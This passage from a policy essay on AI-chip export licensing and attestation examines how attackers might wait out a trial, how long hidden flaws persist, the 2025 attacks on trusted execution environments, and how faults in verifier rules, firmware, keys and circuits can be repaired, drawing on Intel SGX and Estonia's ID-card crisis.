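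If the service uses the exploit every year, its average gain is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 units, and *V* is 4.8/0.73, or about 6.6. If it waits for the large opportunity, *q* is 0.2, *G* is 20, and *V* is 4/0.298, or about 13.4. Waiting therefore doubles the exploit's value. The service would do better to attack immediately only if a single opportunity were worth at least about 7 units, or roughly 3,600 chips.

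These figures are illustrative, but Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for attacks using previously unknown flaws. If the risk of discovery were constant, 31% of such attacks would last more than a year, which is close to the 30% above.

An attacker with a very stealthy exploit would use it during the trial instead of waiting, but the authority might not learn from the attack. In the example, the service would attack the 500 chips if stealth were above about 84%. The authority probably would not notice an exploit that is so likely to survive being used, so the trial could look uneventful whether the service attacked or waited.

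Real states are not always so patient. Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to four past cases and think it explains three of them. For example, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, relied on four unknown flaws, any of which somebody might have fixed, so its designers had good reason to use it quickly. The exception is China's decision in 2010 to stop exporting rare earths during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but it and other countries then invested in new suppliers, so China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited for a more important dispute. They judged stealth and persistence with hindsight, so the three cases that fit are weak support for the model. The exception suggests that a trial might sometimes draw out an attack that a more careful state would have saved.

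### How long hidden flaws last

The argument that attackers would wait until after a trial depends on their methods still working later, and the best evidence on that comes from ordinary software. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examines records of just over 200 exploits from a private group that develops them. Each used a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw for which the vendor has released no fix. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after the group found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stock.

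The last figure suggests a yearly persistence of about 94%, while an average life of 6.9 years suggests about 87% if the risk is constant. The two estimates needn't agree exactly, because RAND calculated the average life from a survival model of 127 exploits and the yearly figure as a median over separate periods.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more rediscovery. They searched the records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL for serious flaws that two parties had reported independently. The overall rate was 12.7%. (They had published higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, but revised them after finding that some duplicates came from Google's automated tests or from the same person reporting twice.)

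| | RAND | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Just over 200 exploits, 2002–2016 | 2,679 flaws, 2009–2017 |
| First finder | One private group | Anyone who reported the flaw |
| What counts as rediscovery | Outsiders find and disclose a flaw the group holds | A second party reports the flaw before a fix is public |
| Rate within 90 days | 0.87% | 9.5% for Chrome, 20.2% for Android |
| Rate within a year | 5.76% | 10.8% for Chrome, 21.9% for Android |

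Differences between the samples explain much of the gap. People who report flaws to vendors often use similar automated tools and find the same easy flaws. RAND suggests that private exploit developers look for different flaws and use different techniques, so others are less likely to find the same ones. Herr and colleagues' method also misses some rediscoveries, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is available. Their sample is larger than RAND's and its data are public, whereas outsiders can't check RAND's data.

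RAND's sample is probably the better guide to a state's licensing exploit, because it was meant to resemble what a government might hold. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* objects that RAND measured how often flaws become public, while critics of government secrecy worry more about rival states finding them in secret. That limitation is serious in a debate about whether governments should disclose flaws, but it matters less here because a second state that kept the licensing flaw secret would leave the first state's exploit working.

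Exploits that are bought and sold may not last as long. Logan Brown, who ran the exploit seller Exodus Intelligence, told Motherboard that in his experience the average was closer to one year, with a maximum of three (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). In RAND's data, the exploits that the group had bought from others lasted 1.4 years on average. If the risk of losing an exploit is constant over time, these averages imply only a 37% and a 49% chance, respectively, that it lasts a year. A service that buys its exploits therefore has more reason to use them early than one that finds its own.

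None of these figures comes from chip licensing. Fewer people can examine a data centre chip's firmware than can examine a web browser, so flaws in the firmware might last longer. However, RAND found no significant difference in how long flaws lasted between open and closed source code in its small sample.

### Is AI shortening the life of hidden flaws?

Both studies are older than the AI systems that now find serious flaws. The clearest sign of change comes from Linux, the open source operating system. In *Significant raise of reports*, Willy Tarreau (2026) wrote that the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and was now getting five to ten a day, most of them correct. Every day, the list also received duplicate reports, in which different people had found the same bug, which he said had never happened before.

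Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes kernel documentation saying that several researchers often use AI to find the same bug on the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* quotes Torvalds, who created Linux, as concluding that such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret". This is good evidence that rediscovery has risen for open code that many people search with the same tools. It doesn't provide a new yearly rate or much information about flaws that those tools miss.

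A rediscovered flaw also has to be fixed before the exploit stops working. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, finds no noticeable change in repair times. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outsiders' reports to vendors, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Chrome was faster with reports that credited an AI system, fixing them in 16 to 26 days. But when finders sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, the maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of them, a problem that predates language models.

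Flaws in licensing may be harder for AI to find than flaws in Linux. The examples of AI-discovered flaws in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) are mainly memory errors, in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of memory. A licence check could instead fail because its rules are wrong, for example if it accepts an old licence after a restart.

Arteris' *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found flaws in smartphone firmware and encryption libraries, but that nobody had reported a notable AI discovery of a flaw in silicon by late May 2026. Arteris, which sells tools for checking chip designs, thinks this is partly because models have few public designs to learn from, and expects it to change. AI may therefore threaten a firmware licence sooner than one built into the chip's circuits.

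The effect also depends on how often the code changes. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a pool of undiscovered flaws that shrinks as people find them and grows as developers add new code. Without new flaws, faster discovery eventually empties the pool. A small licence check might come close to having no undiscovered flaws if its code never changed, but it might not if it received new firmware every month.

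In Axelrod and Iliev's model, more searching for flaws makes attackers less patient, because an exploit they save is less likely to remain usable. In the licensing example, suppose that using the exploit always cuts its chance of survival by two thirds. Persistence would then have to fall from 90% to about 31% before the service preferred to attack the trial. That would require extremely fast discovery. AI might make a trial more revealing, but the maker could also use the same tools to find flaws without a trial. Nvidia already has access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders.

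### Attackers with reasons to act now

Smugglers are less likely to wait. Axelrod and Iliev point out that the stakes are roughly constant for criminals who exploit stolen credit card details, so they do best to use an exploit as soon as they can and for as long as it works. A smuggler with 500 locked chips is in a similar position. If the stakes in the example were 1 unit every year, using the exploit each year would be worth about 1.4 units, while waiting for a better year would be worth nothing. The miners who unlocked Nvidia's limiter had the same reason to act quickly.

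This reply applies to smugglers and to commercial operators whose chips the licence restricts. It doesn't apply in observation-only mode, and even during enforcement a large cloud company might hesitate to attack if it would lose its supply of chips when caught. If a smuggler attacks, the authority would learn the method only if something exposed the attack, such as an inspection that found chips running without genuine licences.

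Researchers have the opposite incentive, because they gain credit by publishing. Matt Blaze did not need to wait until the government relied on Clipper to reveal that its checksum was too short. Credit best motivates academics and independent researchers who can get the hardware and are free to publish. It motivates people who sell exploits less, because publishing an exploit would destroy its market value.

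A bounty might persuade some of those sellers to go to the maker instead. Herr and colleagues cite research showing that by 2012, outsiders reported more of Chrome's critical flaws than Google's own staff did. Google ran a bounty programme, but the finding doesn't show how many of those outsiders would have reported the flaws without it. Herr and colleagues say the effect of bounties on disclosure is still unclear, and that malicious buyers are almost always willing to pay more than the maker. Smugglers who earn more from a working exploit are therefore less likely to respond to a bounty than people who would rather deal with the maker.

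Red teams look for flaws whether or not anyone relies on the feature, so the stakes matter less to them. The record of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, suggests that skilled teams can produce reports that vendors act on. *SoK* counts 351 fixes from 376 Project Zero reports between 2019 and 2021, or 93%, but this doesn't measure how many flaws the team missed. A red team is a reasonable stand-in for commercial attackers with similar skills and equipment, but a poor one for a state laboratory with methods the team has never seen.

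### Why a state service is the hardest case

A state service may not need bounty money or publication credit. It can often find its own exploits, and in RAND's data these last longer than bought ones. It may also care far more about a future crisis than about the chips in a trial.

A bounty could still expose the service's exploit if somebody else found the same flaw. At RAND's yearly rate, outsiders would find about one exploit in 17. If the service had three unrelated exploits, the chance of outsiders finding all three within a year would be about one in 5,000. A bounty that attracted many more researchers would raise those odds, but probably not for attacks that require rare laboratory equipment.

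The service may also benefit if the trial succeeds. Axelrod and Iliev assume that an attacker can't control the stakes, but here the attacker could raise them by holding back. If an uneventful trial persuades the United States to export many more licensed chips, a service that can forge licences gains access to all of them. If the service attacks during the trial, the government might cancel the exports.

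Officials should therefore change their minds very little when a trial records no state attack. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a particular service can forge licences. If a capable service had a 10% chance of noticeably using that ability during the trial, a clean result should lower their estimate only to about 47%. If a red team that would have found half of such flaws found none, the estimate should instead fall from 50% to about 33%.

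## What does early deployment give to attackers?

An intelligence service that decides not to attack a trial can still study it, and so can smugglers and academic researchers. Some of what they learn becomes useless when the chipmaker next updates its software, but the rest may help them attack chips that the company has not yet designed.

### What attackers can study

A working chip is the most valuable thing attackers gain over the long term. Each chip should have its own private key, so an attacker who reads the key out of one chip can impersonate only that chip. But the same method may work on every chip with the same circuits. The maker can't change the circuits in chips it has already sold, and it may reuse those circuits in the next generation.

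Firmware is usually easier to change than hardware. A mistake in the licence check stops being useful to attackers once every chip has the corrected firmware. But attackers keep some advantage, because knowing the old code helps them understand the new code faster.

Exchanges with the verifier show attackers how often it requests a report, which firmware versions it accepts and how long a reply can take before the verifier raises an alarm. The verifier's staff can change all of these settings on their own servers without modifying the chips.

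Attackers can also learn how the authority's staff respond when a chip stops reporting. A smuggler could find out how many days pass before anyone asks about it, and which explanations the staff accept. The authority can change these habits with new instructions, but only if it realises that someone has been watching.

Attackers benefit more from what they learn in an early trial when they have more time to use it. Ansari's estimates imply that governments could not rely widely on new chips with built-in features before 2031. A trial in 2027 would therefore give attackers at least four years to prepare, if the final version resembled the one in the trial.

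| Gain | After a software update | In the next chip generation |
|---|---|---|
| Chips to take apart | Keeps its value | Useful wherever the maker reuses circuits |
| Firmware to analyse | Known flaws expire, but familiarity with the code remains | Useful if the maker reuses code |
| Exchanges with the verifier | Mostly expires if the verifier's rules change too | Little value |
| Knowledge of how people respond | Keeps its value until procedures change | Keeps its value until procedures change |
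| Time to study | Nobody can take it back | Nobody can take it back |

Research on server processors shows how knowledge gained from attacking a security feature can remain useful after the feature is fixed. In late 2024, a group of academics announced BadRAM, an attack that used $10 of equipment to break the protection AMD's processors give data in memory, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where several of the researchers work, reported that the same team got past both companies' defences in 2025 with new equipment costing less than 50 euros.

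### When does secrecy help?

Many software engineers believe that publishing the details of a system makes it safer, while soldiers usually hide theirs. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief adviser on privacy, tried to explain the difference in a 2004 article. As Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises it, his model depends on how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The combinations give four cases:

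| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Open source: publish | Public domain: publishing makes little difference |
| Helps attackers a lot | Information sharing: a real trade-off | Military: keep it secret |

How much a disclosure helps attackers depends on what they could find out for themselves. Swire compares a hidden pit with a hidden camera in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an earlier draft of his argument. A trespasser may fall into the pit once, but then he and his friends will walk around it. He could pass the camera many times without learning it was there. Shostack (2004) notes in *Swire on Disclosure* that Swire's later model has a variable, *L*, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. Secrecy is most useful when *L* is low, as it is for surveillance.

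The model gives different answers for three parts of a governance feature: its protocol, its keys and its detection rules.

The protocol sets out what the chip and the verifier send each other. An operator who controls the server can learn much of it by watching these messages, so it probably wouldn't stay secret for long. Publishing the protocol lets outsiders look for mistakes, like the checksum in Clipper that Matt Blaze found was too short. The protocol therefore belongs in the open source case.

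Cryptographers have followed a similar rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, since 1883, when the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. If a licensing protocol satisfies this principle, someone who has read the whole design still can't forge a licence.

Kerckhoffs's principle offers no such protection for the keys, because the system's security depends on keeping them secret. Disclosing a key would help attackers enormously and defenders hardly at all, as in the military case. A trial need not expose the authority's signing key, which can stay on the authority's premises. But each chip's private key is in a building that the attacker may own. Kerckhoffs also wanted keys to be easy to change, and a key that the factory fixes permanently in a chip fails that requirement.

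Detection rules are the hardest of the three. Suppose the authority investigates whenever a meter reading differs from the operator's declaration by more than 10%. An operator who knows this can cheat by 9%, however good the cryptography is. Like the camera, the rule works best while it is secret. But honest operators need to know what the authority expects of them, and outsiders who can see a rule might notice that it flags the wrong people. Swire warns that government agencies have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society. The authority could publish what operators must do but keep its investigation thresholds secret.

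The authority might not know if those thresholds leaked. Aitel (2004), a security practitioner, objected on similar grounds to Swire's comparison between computers and physical places, because people notice a stolen chair but may not notice an intruder in their computer. The authority would be safer changing its thresholds from time to time without waiting for evidence of a leak. Swire suggests the same for pits. If the defender keeps filling in old pits and digging new ones, even a perfect map of them soon becomes useless.

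### Settings kept for wartime

Armed forces offer the strongest precedent for withholding part of a system. They keep some settings on radars, radios and other equipment unused in peacetime so that opponents can't study them. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff manual *Electronic Warfare* (2012) calls these settings wartime reserve modes. It defines them as characteristics and procedures that help if opposing commanders don't know about them, but that opponents could exploit or neutralise if they knew in advance. The practice has been formal US policy for decades. *Air Force Instruction 10-703* cites an implementation plan from 1987 and a Joint Chiefs memorandum from 1990.

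These modes protect against "electronic probing", which the manual describes as a military sending signals into a potential enemy's devices to learn what they can do. An operator in a chip trial could similarly probe the verifier by seeing which reports it accepts. A government could therefore prepare extra detection rules and leave them switched off until after the trial.

The precedent is weaker for anything inside the chip. A navy keeps its own radars, but a customer can take a purchased chip to a laboratory and look for circuits that have never been switched on. A reserve mode is also most valuable the first time it is used, and licensing has to work every month for years, so the surprise would soon wear off. A government that withholds a setting from the trial must still test it somewhere, or the setting may fail in use, as the Navy's secret torpedo exploder did after too little testing.

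### The 2025 attacks on attestation

In 2025 researchers published three attacks on the technology that many servers use to prove what they are running. All three required physical access to the server's memory. Modern server processors can create a trusted execution environment, a protected area that hides data from whoever runs the machine, and can sign a statement that the area is genuine. Intel sells this protection as SGX and TDX, and AMD as SEV-SNP.

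| Attack | Researchers | What it defeated | Stated cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | Up to $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | Under 50 euros |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 |

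The upper figure for WireTap comes from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), which puts the equipment for the two DDR4 attacks at $50 to $1,000.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant to AI chips. Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose status was fully trusted and up to date. With that key, they could sign false reports about any processor, pass Nvidia's GPU attestation while running work outside the protected environment, and present another computer's GPU attestation as their own. Nvidia's system relies on the processor's protected environment as its trust anchor, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

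None of the published attacks extracted a key from a GPU. A data centre GPU's memory is also harder to reach than a server's removable modules because it sits in the same package as the processor. The attacks are therefore weak evidence about how hard it would be to break the GPU's own root of trust, but much stronger evidence that a valid GPU signature can mislead a verifier when the machine around the GPU is compromised.

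Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to stop such physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that they are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel cited a 2021 document that had already stated the limits of its memory encryption. Intel also said that an optional integrity feature on newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and advised anyone relying on attestation to understand how well the site protects the hardware.

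In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), security writer Bruce Schneier rejected the makers' position that physical attacks are out of scope, arguing that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to resist. The makers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company it trusts to guard the building. It is little help to an export official, because the person who controls the building may be the smuggler.

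In this episode, early deployment helped both defenders and attackers. Chuang and colleagues could do this work because the processors were already on sale and in use. They bought supplies second-hand and tested their results against real services, including one that handles millions of dollars a month on the Ethereum blockchain. Earlier research had put the cost of similar equipment at about $170,000, and some companies had argued that these attacks needed expensive laboratory equipment. The real cost was at least 170 times lower, which is useful to know for anyone relying on attestation. But the researchers also published their equipment designs, so attackers learned from the work too.

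As with Clipper, the researchers' findings depended mostly on having samples and being free to publish. The live services showed what a forged report could achieve, but the researchers didn't need a government to require attestation first.

Chuang and colleagues report that, since the disclosure, some services appear to have started checking that a processor is in a secure cloud facility before trusting its attestation. That remedy would be circular for AI chips, because a location check relies on the chip's signature and so can't be the only reason to trust that signature. Someone would have to confirm the location independently, for example by visiting.

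### Risks to the companies that host a trial

A flaw in a governance feature could also harm the chips' operator. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that the location checks in the Chip Security Act would create vulnerabilities in every country that buys the chips. Attackers who found a flaw might locate chips in sensitive government or military systems, or use the mechanism to get into those systems and disrupt them. Flaws fixed in newer chips could remain in older ones, adding work for security teams that already struggle with outdated products.

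The Senate bill would require officials to study ways of modifying the functionality of illegally acquired chips. The center also fears that this would lead to a remote kill switch, which criminals or a hostile state could use against lawful owners.

Supporters of the bill reply that location checks need no such power. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's capability. The document also says that a timing check could arrive as a software update, use Nvidia's existing attestation channels, and locate a chip to within about 50 miles without revealing what it is computing. Companies would hold the results and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

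The supporters have the better argument on remote disabling, at least for this bill. The bill calls for studying a kill switch, not requiring one, and software that only answers location requests does not need the ability to stop a chip. Their argument would not cover a licensing law like the one Representative Foster plans, because an attacker who stole the authority's signing key or disabled its renewal service could harm many operators at once.

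A software check may well introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities, as the Action Fund claims, but its agent runs on every server and connects to an outside service, so it is one more program that an attacker could exploit. The data it collects could also be sensitive. Locating chips to within 50 miles is too coarse to find a particular building, but a list of how many chips each customer has in each region could be valuable to a competitor or a foreign military. In a limited trial, these risks would fall mainly on a few hosts, while much of the benefit would go to the government.

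Foreign customers may also doubt the maker's assurances. TRT World reports that China's top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as backdoors that give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denied this, and Transformer describes a statement in which the company said its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and explained why it opposes both. Transformer suggests that Nvidia fears losing the trust of overseas customers, whether or not a particular feature is dangerous.

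Publishing the code could ease some of these worries. The Fleet Intelligence agent is open source, according to TecnoAndroid, so a customer can check what it collects before installing it. Nvidia runs the service that receives the data, so customers can't inspect it in the same way.

### Would attackers get the chips anyway?

Proponents of early deployment can answer many of these concerns by pointing out that attackers will have samples as soon as the chips go on sale, and the evidence for this is strong. Transformer cites a New York Times report that vendors at a Shenzhen market openly sold export-controlled H100s, and a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. The Action Fund cites an estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024. Losing all the chips in a 500-chip trial would add less than 0.4% to that number.

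Early deployment gives attackers little new access to circuits and firmware in chips already on sale, since a state laboratory can get an H100 without a trial. A trial of unreleased chips would give attackers a head start over the normal sales date. A trial could also expose new firmware, which a smuggled chip would not contain unless the maker had published it or offered it to ordinary customers.

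Smuggled chips are less useful for studying the verifier. A smuggler who connected one to the real service would risk revealing its location, and without a connection he could not see how the service responds. A trial participant could legitimately watch those exchanges for months. For Fleet Intelligence, much of that exposure has already happened, because so many customers' GPUs use the service. A trial of a licensing service that nobody had yet used would reveal far more to attackers.

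The reply is weakest for the rules kept on the authority's own servers, because those rules never ship with the chip and attackers can learn about them only from leaks or from the authority's behavior. An operator who saw the result of a daily check could learn a simple rule in about a week, since seven yes-or-no answers are enough, in principle, to distinguish 128 possible thresholds. The operator would learn much less if the only response were an inspection several months later.

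Delaying every result would be unfair to honest operators, who need to know quickly when a chip has failed attestation or missed a renewal. But the authority could report those failures at once without saying whether a pattern of use looked suspicious. That would reveal little about its detection rules during the trial, even to an operator who had taken several of the chips apart.

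## Can faults found in the field be repaired in chips already installed?

Finding a fault in a trial is useful only if somebody can act on it before a government relies on the feature. Sometimes the right response is to wait longer before relying on it, or to leave certain chips out of the scheme. More often the government will want a repair, and how long that takes depends mainly on where the fault is. An authority can correct a rule on its own server in an afternoon, but nobody can change the circuits of a chip that is already installed.

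| Layer | Who makes the repair | What the operator must do | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's rules | The verifier's staff | Usually nothing | The fault is still in the chip |
| Software on the server | The chipmaker or the authority | Install an update | Servers that keep the old version |
| Chip firmware | The chipmaker, sometimes through the server's maker | Install an update and restart | Chips still running the old version |
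| Device keys | The chipmaker revokes the stolen key | Obtain a new key or replace the chip | Anything the verifier accepted before the revocation |
| Circuits and fixed boot code | Nobody, except in a new chip | Replace the chip or accept a workaround | Every chip of that design |

### Rules and server software

If a list of approved firmware omits a legitimate version, Nvidia can add it, and lawful chips running that version will start to pass attestation. Nvidia can also withdraw a list by revoking its certificate, and Nvidia's attestation results have a field that gives the reason. Even Intel's local verifier picks up these changes. But a new rule can only make a faulty chip fail attestation, and attestation alone does not stop that chip from computing.

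Software on the server is almost as easy for the maker to change, but the operator has to install it. For example, Nvidia's advisory about the repaired H100s that wrongly failed attestation concerns drivers from version 550.0 to 550.90.12, so an affected operator could presumably fix the problem by installing a newer driver.

Repairs for wrongful refusals will spread faster than repairs for circumvention paths, even if the maker releases both on the same day. Operators whose lawful chips keep failing will gladly install an update, while those who profit from a fault will avoid the update for as long as they can.

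### Firmware and the return of old versions

CNAS proposes a security module that would block a chip from working unless its firmware was up to date, so operators would have to install patches to keep using it. A monthly licence could have a similar effect, because the authority could refuse to renew it until the operator had installed the patch. Withholding renewal wouldn't work if a flaw in the licence check itself let the chip accept forged licences, because the operator could then keep using the chip without the authority's approval.

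Operators might also install the patch and later return to the old firmware. The maker's signature on the old version stays valid after someone finds a flaw, so a chip that checks only signatures would accept that version again. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number in memory that only allows the number to increase. The chip refuses any firmware older than that minimum.

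*SoK: SGX.Fail* (van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, 2024) describes a related approach in Intel's SGX, the protected environment that many servers use for attestation. Each security update to the processor raises its security version number. The processor can derive the secret keys for its current version and earlier ones, but not later ones. A machine that goes back to old code therefore can't be passed off as an updated one.

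Nvidia describes downgrading to some older firmware versions on working AI chips as "not supported". That could mean only that Nvidia won't help a customer who installs the older version, which wouldn't stop a dishonest operator, or it could mean that the hardware blocks the installation.

Rollback protection makes a bad update harder to undo. Suppose version 6 fixes a flaw that let operators get around the controls, but also rejects valid licences after a power cut. Operators can't return to version 5, so their chips may stand idle until the maker finishes version 7. The maker could wait a few weeks after releasing version 6 before blocking version 5, but dishonest operators could keep using the flaw in the meantime.

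All of this depends on the boot code, the first instructions a chip runs, which check the signature on whatever the chip loads next. Makers often put this code in read-only memory so that nobody can tamper with it. If a flaw in it lets unsigned firmware through, no later update can be trusted to stay in place.

### Why a stolen key needs revocation

A patch can't fix the theft of a chip's private key, because a thief who has copied the key can sign false statements without the chip, as the TEE.fail attack showed. The only remedy is for verifiers to stop accepting that key. The maker revokes the key's certificate, and verifiers check the certificate's status before they trust a signature. Nvidia already runs a service that gives the status of its device identity certificates in real time, as described in its *API Documentation*.

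Revocation also shuts out the genuine chip, so an innocent owner would need a new key or a new chip. And the maker has to know which key to revoke. Intel's older attestation scheme made this difficult because, to protect privacy, its signatures could show that a processor was genuine without showing which processor it was.

The worst case is a method of extracting keys that works on every chip of one design. If the maker revoked only the keys it knew were stolen, other stolen keys would keep working. Revoking all the keys would make every lawful chip of that design fail attestation at once.

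### How long repairs took on Intel's processors

The best evidence on the speed of firmware repairs comes from SGX. Intel writes the fixes, but the processor counts as updated only if a fix loads before the operating system starts. Intel therefore depends on computer and motherboard makers to include its fixes in updates to their own startup firmware.

Van Schaik and colleagues downloaded every startup update they could find from six of these manufacturers and looked for the fixes to six well-known SGX flaws. The median delay between a flaw becoming public and the release of a fix ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 days at Lenovo, and the median across manufacturers was 52 days. These figures understate the delays because they leave out products that never received a fix. Customers also had to install the updates themselves, often by hand, and the researchers could not measure how many did.

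Microsoft released its own updates for three of the six flaws within a week. But Windows loads too late to raise the security version number, so a machine with Microsoft's fix still failed to reach trusted status. Intel has since given operating systems a way to raise the number on platforms that use its newer attestation scheme.

These delays affected the Secret Network, a blockchain that used SGX to keep users' transactions private. According to the timeline in SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, researchers told Intel about a serious flaw on 5 December 2021 and published it on 9 August 2022. Intel planned to complete its recovery by 7 March 2023, seven months after publication. Until then, its attestation service would still report unpatched machines as fully trusted.

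Van Schaik and colleagues used one such machine to obtain the key to every private transaction in the network's history. They warned the developers on 1 October 2022, and the network stopped admitting new machines three days later, 56 days after the flaw became public. Intel then brought its date forward to 29 November, although some popular servers and desktops had to wait until January. The network later changed its key to protect new transactions, but anyone with the old key could still read earlier ones, and nobody can be sure whether someone besides the researchers had already taken it.

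The attestation rule was the easiest layer to repair, and Intel could have changed it quickly. Intel waited to give manufacturers time for the harder job of updating their machines, because a strict rule would have shut out customers who had no fix to install.

CyberLink, which sells PowerDVD, a program for playing Blu-ray films, never applied the strict rule. Few people would update their computer's startup firmware to watch a film, so the program accepted machines with known flaws. The researchers used a flaw that had been public since 2018 to extract the keys that protect the discs.

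AI data centres should handle patches better than people watching films at home, because they have professional staff and large numbers of identical machines. But whenever a patch was late, a licensing authority would face the same choice between rejecting lawful chips and accepting chips it knew were vulnerable.

### Estonia's identity cards

In 2017 Estonia had to repair hundreds of thousands of chips that were already in people's wallets. The chips, made by the German manufacturer Infineon, had a flaw called ROCA in how they created RSA keys, a common type of signing key whose security depends on two large secret prime numbers. To save time, Infineon's software built the primes to a pattern, which left far fewer possible primes than it should have. In a 512-bit key, each 256-bit prime had only 99 bits of randomness.

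An attacker could calculate a private key from the public key without touching the card. The discoverers' announcement, CRoCS's *Vulnerable RSA generation CVE-2017-15361*, puts the cost at $20,000 to $40,000 for the usual 2,048-bit key.

Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, trace the faulty code to 2012 at the latest and estimate that it reached at least tens of millions of devices, many of which had passed demanding security certifications. The researchers found the flaw in January 2017 by looking for statistical patterns in a large number of keys, without seeing any of Infineon's code. The cards worked normally throughout those five years, so everyday use gave no reason to suspect them.

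Estonians use their ID cards to log in to public services and sign contracts. The country's information system authority, RIA, missed an early chance to act. Austria had cancelled certificates affected by the same flaw and warned Estonia, but RIA at first decided that the warning did not concern Estonian cards, according to Postimees' *vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet*. Researchers then contacted RIA directly on 30 August, in a notice quoted in Schneier's *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card*. RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card* records that when a summary of the research came out, officials still saw no reason to suspend any certificates and were testing a remote update.

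On 3 November, after the full research was published, the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reports that about 330,000 cards had received the update by 8 December, many of them through their owners' home computers. By the end of March 2018 the total was 494,000, or 95% of the cards in electronic use, according to RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). Estonia revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 other cards, but those cards remained valid as ordinary identity documents. RIA knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

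The update switched the cards to elliptic curve cryptography instead of repairing Infineon's RSA software. The chip already supported this other way of signing, and the flaw did not affect it. *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by Cybernetica, a company that worked on the problem, estimates that replacing the cards would have taken at least a year.

Estonia also had a remote update system, because it had previously needed to replace some incorrectly coded certificates, and it could use this system to repair a much larger mistake. This is a good argument for early deployment, although designers could also plan an update system without waiting for a mistake. Its main weakness was that it could not handle so many cards at once, which a trial with a few thousand cards would probably not have revealed.

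Other devices with the flaw were harder to repair. Nemec and colleagues found it in laptop security chips, where the manufacturer installs an identity key that nobody can change. An AI chip with a similar fault in its root of trust would have no spare identity unless its designers had included one.

Cardholders also wanted the repair, because they could not sign with a suspended card. Smugglers would have no such incentive if their chips already ran without a valid licence.

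### An off-switch in the circuits

James Petrie has proposed one licensing design in firmware and another in the chip's circuits. He suggested the firmware version as the fastest to deploy, since it would use security hardware that chips already have. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) argues that a sophisticated physical attack might defeat the firmware version at a single weak point. The circuit version, his newer design, uses thousands of security blocks.

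The embedded version should be much harder to tamper with, because an attacker would have to get past thousands of separate circuits without damaging the logic beside them. In the main design, the blocks hold no secret key that an attacker could extract. Petrie aims to stop even a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips.

Much of this strength comes from a design that can't be changed after manufacture, which also makes any mistakes permanent. Because the public key used to check licences is part of the wiring, the authority could not revoke it on installed chips if a thief obtained the matching private key. Petrie proposes reducing the risk by requiring several parties to sign each licence and by giving different batches of chips different keys. If a batch's keys were stolen, its chips would still be vulnerable to forged licences for as long as they remained in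 use.

Having thousands of blocks doesn't protect against a mistake in their shared design, because every copy would contain it. Petrie suggests putting several different designs on each chip, some with different cryptography or none. An attacker would then need to defeat them all. But a single design that wrongly refused valid licences could stop the whole chip. If each of four designs had an independent 2% chance of containing such a fault, the chance that at least one did would be about 8%.

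Even a sound design could prove inconvenient in ways that are hard to change. In Petrie's blocks, the usage allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so the chip needs a new licence after every power cut. If this delayed large training jobs in a trial, the authority could add more signing servers, but it could not make installed chips keep their allowance without power. With firmware licensing, the maker might be able to change the reset rule in an update.

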